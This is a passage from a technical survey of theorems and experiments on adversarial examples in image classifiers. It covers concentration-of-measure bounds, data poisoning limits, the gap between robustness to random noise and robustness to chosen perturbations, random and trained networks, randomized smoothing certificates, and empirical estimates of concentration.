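With a million examples and δ = γ = 1%, the attacker has to replace at most 3,035 of them, or 0.3%. With 10,000 examples, the maximum is 303, or 3%. The maximum therefore rises with the size of the training set but falls as a share of it. The result holds for any undesirable property of the trained classifier, such as an overall error rate above some level, provided that a random training set sometimes produces it.

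Independence is more plausible here than for pixels, because most learning theory already treats training examples as independent draws. But the attacker must know x and see the whole training set before choosing what to replace. In earlier work by two of the researchers, the attacker had to decide on each example without knowing the later ones, and tampering with a share p of the examples raised the error only by an amount proportional to p.

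### One class at a time

If two classes form separate clusters, their mixture is not concentrated, and the general theorem can't be applied to it. Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumes concentration only within a class. Write μ_k for the distribution of class k. The assumption is a transport inequality of Talagrand's:

$$W_2(\nu, \mu_k) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \mu_k)} \quad \text{for every distribution } \nu.$$

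Here W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn μ_k into ν. KL is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much ν differs from μ_k. For a standard Gaussian, σ = 1.

An argument of Katalin Marton's leads from this inequality to adversarial examples. Let p be the classifier's error rate on class k, and let B be the set of inputs to which it gives some other label. If ν is μ_k restricted to B, the relative entropy is ln(1/p), so ν lies at most σ√(2 ln(1/p)) from μ_k. Now let q be the share of the class that is more than ε away from B. Restricting μ_k to those inputs gives a distribution at most σ√(2 ln(1/q)) from μ_k. The two restricted distributions are at least ε apart, so by the triangle inequality

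$$\varepsilon \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)} + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/q)}.$$

With an error rate of p = 1%, at most 1% of the class is still safe from perturbations of size ε = 6.1σ. For a standard Gaussian, the exact size is 4.65σ.

The inequality holds for Gaussians whose variance is at most σ² in every direction, for strongly log-concave distributions and for spheres. If it holds for a distribution, it also holds for the distribution's image under any L-Lipschitz function, with Lσ in place of σ. Dohmatob can therefore derive the spheres result, up to constants, as a special case. The weakness is that the widest direction sets σ. If a class has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in all the others, every distance in the bound is ten times as long as it would be if the standard deviation were 1 in every direction. An error region at the far end of the wide direction can actually be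 that far from most inputs.

### Smooth images of a Gaussian

Many image generators turn a vector z of m independent Gaussian numbers into a picture g(z). Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that the data come from such a generator and that g is smooth. Suppose for simplicity that it has Lipschitz constant L. A classifier of pictures then also divides the space of vectors z into regions, one for each label. Let Φ(aᵢ) be the probability of all labels other than i. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, expanding the region of those other labels by η/L covers at least Φ(aᵢ + η/L). The part that the expansion adds has label i, and a step of η/L in z changes the picture by at most η. Adding up over the labels,

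$$P(\text{label changes within } \eta) \ge \sum_i \left[\Phi(a_i + \eta/L) - \Phi(a_i)\right].$$

With two equally common labels, half of all pictures lie within 0.67L of a picture with another label, even if the classifier makes no errors. With ten labels the distance is 0.36L, and with a thousand it is 0.20L, because more labels mean more boundaries. The typical length of z is about √m, so if g neither stretches nor shrinks distances much, 0.36L is about 3.6% of a typical picture's length at m = 100.

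The bound is exact if g preserves distances and a single plane separates two labels in the space of z. More fragmented regions leave far more inputs close to another label. For example, if m = 100 and two labels alternate in a checkerboard with cells of side 1, at least 99% of inputs lie within 0.05 of the other label, compared with 4% when a plane through the origin separates the labels.

The perturbed pictures in this theorem all come from the generator, but a real attacker can add any pattern. Fawzi and colleagues show that a classifier can limit the damage by first replacing each input with the nearest picture the generator can produce. If an attacker moves a generated picture x to x′, the replacement is no farther from x′ than x is, so it is at most twice as far from x as x′ is. The modified classifier can therefore withstand arbitrary changes at least half as large as the changes between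 generated pictures that the original could withstand.

The theorem explains only part of the fragility of real networks, because it allows classifiers far more robust than those tested. The researchers trained a generator with m = 100 on CIFAR-10 and measured how large a change fooled several networks on a quarter of the generated pictures. According to the theorem, a change of 10% of the typical picture length is enough to do this to any classifier. Two standard networks failed at about 0.02%, and a network trained on attacked images failed at 0.2%. When the attacker could use only generated pictures, the networks failed at 0.5% to 0.8%. Some of the gap comes from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness, but when the change is measured in z, where smoothness plays no part, the theorem's limit is still four to six times as large as the measured values.

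### Bounded densities on the cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which are points in the unit cube. Let U_c be the maximum of the probability density of class c, and suppose the classifier gives label c to at most half of the cube's volume. A random member of class c is then either misclassified already or within a Euclidean distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

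$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

(The original statement has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this is a misprint and that the proof gives π.)

The proof of the bound applies Φ to each coordinate of a Gaussian vector, which gives a uniform point of the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so this map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least 2.5. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality therefore holds on the cube with ε multiplied by √(2π). Points with labels other than c fill at least half the cube, so the region more than ε away from all of them has volume at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). Only members of class c in that region are safe, and the probability that a member of the class falls there is at most U_c times the region's volume.

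If a class is spread evenly over half of the cube, U_c is 2, and at least 98.6% of its members are within distance 1 of a failure. By comparison, two random points in the cube are typically 22.6 apart at d = 3,072 and 158 apart at d = 150,528. A similar theorem shows that changing at most b coordinates is enough to reach a failure with probability at least 1 − 2U_c e^(−b²/d). For the same class at d = 3,072, changing 136 coordinates is enough for 99% of members.

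The result depends almost entirely on U_c. Suppose a class is uniform on a smaller cube, with side s instead of 1. Its volume is s^d, so U_c is s^(−d), which grows exponentially with d. At d = 3,072, the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 10 for s = 0.9, or about 26 for s = 0.5, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the unit cube.

Larger images make the condition stricter still. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rewrite the bound in terms of the mean squared change per coordinate, γ = ε²/d:

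$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi d\gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{d\gamma}}.$$

If U_c stays fixed, this bound tends to 1 as d grows, however small γ is. But U_c can easily grow faster than the exponential term shrinks. With d = 150,528 and a root-mean-square change of 1% of the brightness range (γ = 0.0001), the bound already gives no guarantee if the class uses only 99.96% of each pixel's range. Data on a lower-dimensional surface have no finite density in the cube. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first adding a little noise to such data, which makes U_c finite but possibly enormous. Whether image classes are spread out enough for the theorem to give a useful bound has to be measured, and a later section discusses this.

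### When the true label changes too

Two of the five theorems apply to perfect classifiers. A perfect classifier never misclassifies anything, so these two theorems can't be about misclassified inputs. The table compares all five, and its last column assumes an error rate of 1% for the theorems that require errors.

| Data | Must the classifier err? | What counts as a failure | Distance that reaches 99% of inputs |
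|---|---|---|---|
| Inner of two concentric spheres | Yes | A wrong label for the changed input | about 4.7/√d |
| Normal Lévy family (here the unit sphere) | Yes | A wrong label for the changed input | 5.6/√d |
| One class with transport constant σ | Yes | Any label but the original class | 6.1σ |
| Lipschitz image of a Gaussian, ten equal labels | No | Any change of label | 1.8L |
| One class, uniform on half of the cube | No | Any label but the original class | 1.0 |

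With the two hemispheres in the first section, for example, a step across the equator changes the label because the right answer changes. The same can happen in the last row of the table. If the true class depends only on whether x₁ is below or above ½, every point of the cube is within ½ of a place where the label correctly changes.

The same objection applies to the theorem about generated images, because its proof holds for the true labelling as well as for a classifier. If ten true classes are equally common, half of all images must lie within 0.36L of an image that truly belongs to another class. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and conclude that, if small changes can't fool human viewers, no generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images. We might therefore learn more from the theorem about images than about classifiers.

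*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarizes these results as showing that any division of a sphere, ball or cube into a few sizeable parts leaves most points near another part. This includes the division by true labels. A theorem that doesn't assume the classifier makes errors therefore shows a defect in the classifier only if the distance to the other part is too short to change the true label, and none of the theorems establishes that.

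Theorems that assume some error avoid this problem if they use the error-region definition, but they don't explain why the errors exist. Shafahi and colleagues note that their guarantee of wrong labels would not apply to a classifier that labels only a small part of the cube and declines to answer elsewhere. An attacker could still push images into the part where it declines, which degrades the service but is often less harmful than a confident mistake.

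### Existence and search

All five theorems concern whether a nearby failure exists. The isoperimetric inequality gives the probability of an expansion without locating the set that was expanded. In their survey, Bastounis and colleagues record whether each result comes with an attack algorithm, and the theorems on spheres, generated images and the cube do not. Gilmer and colleagues mention that finding a neural network's nearest error is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast in every case. Shafahi and colleagues list computational difficulty as one reason a classifier might be safe in practice even though adversarial examples exist.

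This is a strong objection to treating the theorems as predictions of successful attacks, but it does little to show that present networks are safe. An attacker needs only a close error, not the nearest one, and the slope of the network's output usually points towards one. The attack on the concentric spheres used only this slope. An attacker without access to the network has a harder task because steps in random directions achieve very little, as the next section explains.

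Attackers may not need access to the classifier, however. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that agree on nearly all inputs share most of their adversarial examples. If the two disagree on at most 1% of generated images, and no label is much more common than the rest, then for at least 81% of images there is a change of length 2L that alters both classifiers' answers. An attacker could therefore search for the change on their own model. The theorem again guarantees only that a shared change exists, so the one the attacker finds may not alter both answers.

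The gap between proving that a failure exists and finding it is wider for data poisoning. The proof uses the nearest bad training set out of all possible ones, but an attacker searching by trial and error would have to train a new model for each candidate.

### How small is a small change?

In the Gaussian example, a change of 2.33 is small compared with the length of the inputs. Its total length stays the same as d grows, but its root-mean-square size per coordinate falls from 0.042 at d = 3,072 to 0.006 at d = 150,528. That average can hide a large change to one coordinate. If the error region is x₁ > 2.33, the shortest route from the centre moves x₁ by 2.33 standard deviations and changes no other coordinate.

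A corollary in Dohmatob's paper states that if an attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε, the ε needed to fool a classifier is smaller than the Euclidean distance by a factor of √d. This is false for the region x₁ > 2.33, where changing the other coordinates doesn't help the attacker, so the ℓ∞ and Euclidean distances are equal. The factor of √d applies only if the boundary is at an angle to all the axes, as it was for the linear classifier with equal weights in the first section. Shafahi and colleagues found the same limitation on the cube, where their guarantee for ℓ∞ is no better than the one for Euclidean distance. They note that some sets come close to matching this guarantee.

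Adding pixels does not by itself let a smaller change cause an error either. Shafahi and colleagues consider enlarging each image of a handwritten digit by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the number of pixels, d, by b². They prove that if every classifier of the small images is vulnerable at Euclidean distance ε, then every classifier of the large ones is vulnerable at distance bε, and vice versa. This is because a classifier for one size can be used for the other after the image is enlarged or averaged down. Since the distance grows by a factor of b and the number of pixels by b², the root-mean-square change per pixel stays the same. Concentration in the larger cube doesn't help the attacker because the enlarged images fill almost none of it.

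Comparing the size of a change with the length of the input can also be misleading, because most of that length may have nothing to do with the class. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have variance 1 in every coordinate and centres 4.65 apart. The best possible classifier uses the plane midway between the centres and is wrong on 1% of each class. Half of each class lies within 2.33 of the plane, as the theorem implies. A shift of 4.65 along the line between the centres turns one class exactly into the other, so no classifier could be expected to ignore it, even though it is only 1.2% of the typical input length at d = 150,528.

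If the centres are 28 apart instead, the midway plane has an error rate of around 10⁻⁴⁴, and a typical input is 14 away from it. Another classifier for the same data might be wrong on 1% of each class. Half of its inputs would then lie within 2.33 of a point it misclassifies, in a direction that hardly affects which class they belong to. Researchers worry about this kind of fragility in image classifiers, but it is avoidable here, since the midway plane does not have it.

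## Stable under random noise, unstable under chosen changes

An image classifier can still label a picture correctly after random noise has visibly degraded it, yet mislabel it after a chosen change too small to see. Both behaviours can be explained by the fact, from the first section, that in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction. Suppose an input lies at distance ε from a flat decision boundary. An attacker can reach the boundary with a step of length ε straight towards it. A random step typically moves the input towards or away from the boundary by only about 1/√d of the step's length, so it has to be about √d times as long to cover the same distance. That factor is 55 at d = 3,072 and 388 at d = 150,528.

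### A thousand weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a problem simple enough to work out by hand in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1, and each of many features has mean ηy and independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. With 1,000 features and η = 0.1, the sign of a single feature matches the label only 54% of the time. The average of all 1,000 has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.032, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

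If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.2 against the label, a fifth of the noise already in each feature, the average moves from 0.1y to −0.1y and accuracy falls to 0.1%. If coin tosses decide the direction of each shift instead, the shifts nearly cancel in the average, and accuracy only drops from 99.92% to 99.90%. The total change has Euclidean length 6.3 in both cases. Even coin-toss shifts of 3, which are 15 times as large, leave accuracy at 84%.

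The full problem has one more feature, which equals the label with probability 95% and has the opposite sign otherwise. A classifier that uses only this strong feature is right 95% of the time, and no shift smaller than 1 can change its prediction. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e against shifts of 2η, so the limit on robust accuracy falls as ordinary accuracy rises. The limit is 76% at 96% ordinary accuracy and 19% at 99%.

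The proof considers inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features are typical of the negative class. Without an attack, these inputs come from the 5% of negative examples whose strong feature is wrong. An attack produces them from the 95% of positive examples whose strong feature is right. Answering "positive" on them therefore raises robust accuracy 19 times as much as it lowers ordinary accuracy. A classifier with a very low ordinary error rate can hardly ever answer "positive" on them, so it fails under attack.

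This trade-off comes from the data distribution, so no amount of training data removes it. An objection from the previous section also applies here. Shifting all 1,000 weak features by 0.2 turns one class's weak features exactly into the other's, so any classifier that makes good use of them must change its answer. The example shows how tiny changes add up, but it doesn't show that the classifier has learned anything wrong.

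Training determines which features a classifier relies on. Adversarial training replaces each training example with the most damaging version within the attacker's budget and trains the classifier on it. For weak features with η at least 4/√d, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear method reaches over 99% ordinary accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, the same method relies on the strong feature and gets 95% on both. They saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits, where ordinary training gave weight even to weakly informative pixels, while adversarial training ignored them. Adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy on the full data sets, but could improve it when there were only a few training images.

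### Between random and worst-case changes

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, separated robustness to random noise from robustness to attacks for linear and quadratic classifiers. A year later, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to curved boundaries and to attackers who are only partly free. Such an attacker must stay within a random m-dimensional subspace but may choose the best direction inside it. If the boundary is flat, the shortest successful change then has length of about

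$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\varepsilon.$$

Let w be the unit vector along the shortest path to the boundary. The best direction inside the subspace is the projection of w onto it. By symmetry, this projection has a squared length of m/d on average, so each unit of movement in that direction gains only about √(m/d) towards the boundary. With m = 1, the attacker can only move forwards or backwards along a random line. Half of all such lines reach the boundary within about 1.5√d times the shortest distance. The distance to the boundary varies widely between random lines, but the variation between random subspaces shrinks quickly as m grows.

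An attacker doesn't need many directions to choose from. At d = 150,528, a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions contains a successful change only ten times as long as the shortest one in the full space. One demonstration restricted the change to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random places and sizes. A network labelled the altered picture a pineapple, though the text was invisible.

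The √(d/m) rule can fail when the boundary is curved. Over a sideways distance of √(d/m)·ε, where ε is the distance to the boundary, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about dε²/(2mR). This bend has to be small compared with ε for the rule to hold, so Fawzi and colleagues require R to be at least 5(d/m)ε. For m = d/100, that is 500ε. For a single random direction at d = 150,528, it is over 750,000ε, so the boundary must be extremely flat.

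They tested the rule on four image networks. With m = d/100, the shortest successful changes were on average 4% to 10% longer than predicted, which is good evidence that the boundaries are fairly flat over those distances. They couldn't measure the curvature in so many dimensions, but estimates from two-dimensional slices met their condition at m = d/1000. They did not establish that the condition holds for single random directions. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise.

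### Why a noise test can miss the problem

Engineers might test a classifier by adding random noise to an input many times and checking whether the label changes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how often such a test succeeds. If the boundary is flat and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius r, then

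$$P(\text{label changes}) \le \frac12\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

With noise ten times as long as the shortest attack, the bound is one in 10 million at d = 3,072. At d = 150,528 it is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so no feasible number of trials would be enough to find the boundary.

The exponential decline assumes that r/ε stays fixed as d grows. Noise of a fixed size per pixel violates this assumption because its total length grows like √d. Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in every coordinate crosses a flat boundary with probability Φ(−ε/s), which doesn't depend on d. When s = ε, this probability is about 16%. For this reason, Sutton and colleagues warn that noise with a fixed ℓ∞ size needs care.

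They also built a model in which accuracy, vulnerability and stability under noise occur together. Two classes fill two balls of radius 1 whose centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier uses the plane midway between them. Most of each ball's volume is close to the equator that runs parallel to this plane, so a typical input is about ε from the plane even though the balls overlap heavily. With uniform classes, ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, their theorems give the following guarantees:

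- The classifier is wrong on at most one input in 10 million.
- All but one input in 10 million can be pushed into the other class by a change of length 0.2.
- A random change of length up to 0.2 leads to a wrong label with probability below 0.003%.
- A change that carries one input 0.1 past the plane also fools another random member of the same class with probability at least 95%.

An attacker can find the right direction from the gradient of the loss, since a small step along it raises the loss fastest. The classes needn't be uniform. If their density is at most A times the uniform density, each failure bound grows by a factor of A, and at these values of d and ε the accuracy guarantee still holds for A in the hundreds of thousands. But this model has the same weakness as the thousand features. A shift of 0.2 moves one ball exactly onto the other, and for uniform classes no classifier is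 more accurate than the midway plane.

A second model shows the effect of the margin, the gap between the data and the boundary. Its two classes are the halves of a ball cut through its centre, so most inputs are about 1/√d from the cut. A random change of length 0.5 moves an input a comparable distance, about 0.5/√d, towards or away from the cut, and a short calculation shows that this changes about 15% of labels for any large d. If the halves are moved apart so that every input is at least 0.1 from the boundary, the chance of a label changing falls below 10⁻²⁷ at d = 3,072. A small margin is therefore enough to make random noise very unlikely to change a label, while the boundary remains close enough for an attacker to cross.

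### What the noise experiments found

Sutton and colleagues tested small networks on pairs of classes from three image collections. They also tested two standard ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes. For each correctly classified image, they followed the gradient in a straight line and recorded the shortest step that changed the label. They then tried 2,000 random changes at several multiples of that length. In the table, "attackable" is the share of correctly classified images whose label the straight-line attack could change. The noise columns give the share of attackable images whose label changed in at least one of the 2,000 trials.

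| Test images | Accuracy | Attackable | Noise 2 times as long | Noise 5 times as long | Noise 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pairs of classes | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs, pairs of classes | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
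| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

The figures for pairs of classes are medians. In one picture of a cat, random noise ten times as long as an attack changed some pixel by 1.83, on a scale where the full range from black to white is 1. The network still recognised the cat in about 96% of trials.

These results support a large gap between random and chosen changes, but not the exponential rate. For a flat boundary at d = 3,072, the formula implies that noise ten times as long as the attack would succeed at least once in 2,000 trials for at most 0.02% of images. The measured figure for CIFAR-10 was 41%. One likely reason for the difference is that measuring along a straight line in the gradient direction overestimates the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were 60% of the measured one, a rough calculation gives at least an even chance of one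 or more successes in 2,000 trials. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

Adding noise during training did not consistently make networks harder to attack. Sutton and colleagues trained networks on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, adding noise of up to the full brightness range to every pixel. Test accuracy fell by 5 to 21 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The share of attackable images rose for five pairs and fell for four.

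Researchers continue to propose noise-based tests. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) offers a measure that treats the network as a black box and gives a likely upper bound on its mean squared error under random perturbations. The measure is useful where the threat is a noisy sensor, but it gives no assurance against an attacker, who can choose a direction that random noise is unlikely to produce.

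### Networks with random weights

Training usually starts from random weights, and networks in that state already have adversarial examples in the prediction-change sense. The simplest case is a linear function w·x whose weights w point in a random direction. The input x is now fixed and the weights are random, but the two are still nearly perpendicular. The distance from x to the boundary w·x = 0 is therefore within about |x|/√d, which is 1.8% of the input's length at d = 3,072 and 0.26% at d = 150,528.

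*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that the same distance applies, up to a constant, to random networks with several layers. A ReLU network sets every negative signal to zero after each layer, so its output is made up of linear pieces. For an input of length √d, with high probability, the output is at most of constant size, its gradient has at least a constant length, and the gradient barely changes in a ball around the input. A single gradient step of constant length is therefore enough to change the sign of the output, and this step is only about 1/√d of the input's length.

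The theorem requires every layer to be wider than some power of the logarithm of the largest width. It extends earlier results for two-layer networks and for networks whose width shrinks rapidly from layer to layer. The constant in the distance grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the theorem is informative only for fairly shallow networks. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the number of layers grows like a suitable power of d, a random network computes an almost constant function, so no nearby input flips the sign of its output.

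Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position of the picture. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), Daniely showed that such networks with random weights have adversarial examples by treating the randomness of the weights as randomness of the input. Each position holds several numbers, called channels. Rotating the channels in the same way at every position is equivalent to rotating the first layer's random weights, which doesn't change their distribution. A random network at a fixed input therefore behaves like a fixed network at a randomly rotated input. If the activation functions are odd, meaning that σ(−t) = −σ(t), the output is positive for half of the rotations and negative for the other half. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that almost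 every rotated input is close to one whose output has the opposite sign.

The guaranteed distance is of order |x|/√c, where c is the number of channels, and it can be shorter when the channel vectors at different positions point in different directions. The number of channels may be far below d, the total number of input values. The bound is useless for a colour photograph, which has only three channels per pixel. The theorem also proves only that the change exists. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) improved both points in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step finds a change of order |x|/√d, which is essentially the shortest possible distance. Their proof covers smooth activation functions but not ReLU. It also requires a fixed number of layers, enough channels in each, and channel counts that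 shrink from layer to layer.

### What training changes

A random network's sensitive direction depends on its random weights, so two independent random networks have nearly perpendicular gradients at the same input. An attack on one is therefore little better than random noise against the other. Training on the same data can align networks' weaknesses. In the problem with 1,000 weak features, any classifier that learns to use them fails under the same shift. Tsipras and colleagues use this to explain why attacks often transfer between separately trained networks.

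Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks remain nearly linear after training. Later work used a different argument to prove that trained networks can be vulnerable. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) analyses two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With the usual loss functions, training tends towards solutions that satisfy certain conditions for a maximal margin. In the settings studied, every network that satisfies these conditions is vulnerable to input changes that are small in Euclidean distance, and the same change works for all the training examples.

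*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) adds that, for clustered data, such networks also classify new inputs well. The harmful change depends only on the data distribution, so an attacker wouldn't need to see the trained network. In both papers, a robust network exists that classifies the data correctly, so they are better evidence of a fault in training than Tsipras and colleagues' example, where no classifier could be both robust and highly accurate on the data. But the proofs cover only two-layer networks, which are much simpler than modern image classifiers.

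### Turning noise into a guarantee

Random noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples, but it can rule them out for a modified classifier. In randomised smoothing, engineers take a classifier f and build a new one, g. To label x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, applies f, and repeats this many times. Its answer is the label that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives this label with probability p > ½, no change shorter than

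$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter g's answer.

The proof bounds how much p can fall when x moves by a vector v. Let A be the set of inputs to which f gives the most common label. The ratio between the new and old noise densities at a point depends only on how far that point lies in the direction of v. Therefore, among all sets that, like A, have probability p before the move, the one that loses the most probability is a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to v. Its probability after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |v|/σ), which stays above ½ while |v| < R. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality has the same form, and half-spaces are also its extreme case, but it concerns expanding a set rather than shifting it.

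With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius R is 1.16. Engineers estimate p from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would raise R only to about 4.3σ.

Sutton and colleagues argue that defences and certificates based on random noise need exponentially many samples, since almost none of the noisy copies would cross the boundary. That is correct when searching for f's adversarial examples with noise only a few times as long as the attack. It doesn't apply to smoothing, because the guarantee is about g and uses the share of copies that keep the label, so no copy has to cross the boundary. Smoothing also uses much longer noise. At d = 150,528 and σ = 0.25, the noise has a length of about 97, while the guaranteed radius at p = 0.99 is 0.58. If f has a flat boundary at distance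 ε, then p = Φ(ε/σ), and the formula gives R = ε exactly. The number of samples needed to estimate p to a given precision does not depend on d.

The drawback is that f has to recognise very noisy images. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that g labels correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached 49% at a radius of 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. A change of length 0.5 is still very small for a large image. Spread evenly over 150,528 coordinates, it alters each by a third of one brightness level out of 255.

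### Why smoothing is weaker for ℓ∞ changes

An ℓ∞ change of ε can have a Euclidean length of ε√d, so a Gaussian certificate with radius R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. A common ℓ∞ limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.7 at d = 3,072 and 12.2 at d = 150,528. With p = 0.99, σ must be 0.75 for the smaller image and 5.2 for the larger one, which is about five times a pixel's full brightness range.

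Noise with a different shape can't avoid this in general, as two papers from 2020 proved. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, by Kumar, Levine and colleagues, covers a broad class of noise whose coordinates are independent and identically distributed. The largest ℓ∞ radius such noise can certify shrinks like 1/√d, as it does for Gaussian noise. *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, by Blum, Dick and colleagues, covers any noise distribution. To guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every possible f, the noise must have variance of order dε² or more in 99% of the coordinates.

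The example of the thousand weak features shows where this limit comes from. Suppose f adds up all the coordinates and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ gives the total a standard deviation of σ√d, while an attacker who raises every coordinate by ε moves it by dε. When ε√d is well above σ, the attacker can change a label that the noise rarely changes. A certificate based only on how often f gives each label has to allow for an f of this kind, even if the real classifier is very different. The theorem does not apply to methods that examine the weights of f.

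Higher resolution does not always make the guarantee worse. The enlarged images in the previous section consist of b × b blocks of identical pixels, so f can average each block and tolerate a σ that is b times as large. The Euclidean radius and √d then both grow by a factor of b, and the certified ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The guarantee gets worse when the added coordinates carry new information. Natural images fall somewhere between these two cases.

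## Whether real data meet the premises

The inevitability theorems cover spheres, Gaussians, cubes and distributions made by applying a smooth function to a Gaussian. They apply to photographs only if every set with a noticeable share of all photographs gains a much larger share when nearby photographs are added. Researchers can estimate this growth from samples. For small images, the estimates are far too low to account for how often trained networks fail under attack. The estimates don't identify the real cause of these failures, because a robust classifier can exist even if no known training method finds it.

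### Estimating concentration from samples

For an error rate a and a distance ε, define

$$h(a, \varepsilon) = \inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon) : \mu(E) \ge a\}.$$

Every classifier with an error rate of at least a has an adversarial risk of at least h(a, ε). Nobody can compute h exactly for images, because that would require knowing their distribution μ and searching every possible set E. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated h by counting images in a sample and searching only sets with simple shapes. For ℓ2 changes they used unions of T balls, and for ℓ∞ changes everything outside T boxes. They proved that the smallest expansion among such sets converges to h as T grows, provided the sample has at least T⁴ images. More flexible shapes are risky because a region that expands little on the sample may expand a lot on new images, as happened when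 the researchers tried regions defined by neural networks.

For ℓ∞ changes, the algorithm finds dense clusters of images, covers them with boxes and treats everything else as the error region. An error inside a dense cluster would be close to every image in it, so an error region that expands slowly has to avoid the clusters. The researchers chose each region using training images and measured its expansion on separate test images.

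They compared the results with networks that Madry and colleagues had trained adversarially in 2018. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, the network mislabelled 1.20% of the digits without an attack and 10.70% under attack. The algorithm found a region that held 1.35% of the digits and grew to 8.28% when expanded by the allowed changes, so the network seemed close to the best possible. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, the network failed on 53% of images under attack, while a region similar in size to its ordinary error rate grew to only 29%. For ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5 on MNIST, a region grew from 1.08% to 2.12%, while the most robust network in the comparison failed on 20%.

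Mahloujifar and colleagues describe these figures as estimated lower bounds on adversarial risk. Each figure is an upper estimate of h, because another region of the same size may expand less, so it is not a proven lower bound. A better search can only lower the figure, which would widen the gap between the failures that concentration makes unavoidable and those observed in networks.

### A better search

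Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) developed such a search in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They first tried it on 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian with d = 784, for which the exact answer is known. If a region holds half the probability, its expansion by an ℓ∞ distance of 1 must hold at least 84.13%. Their search found a half-space whose expansion covered 84.18% of the samples. Every region found by the box method expanded to cover all the samples.

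Half-spaces are convenient because there is a formula for the distance to them. If x lies outside the half-space w·x + b ≤ 0, its ℓ∞ distance from it is

$$\frac{w\cdot x + b}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

The half-space therefore expands slowly if the data vary widely along w and the sum of the absolute weights is small. For a standard Gaussian, the best choice puts all the weight on one coordinate. This gives regions like x₁ > 2.33, where changing the other coordinates doesn't help an attacker, as an earlier section showed. For images, the algorithm tries each principal component as w, raises its entries to various powers to make the weights more or less even, and keeps the direction with the smallest expansion.

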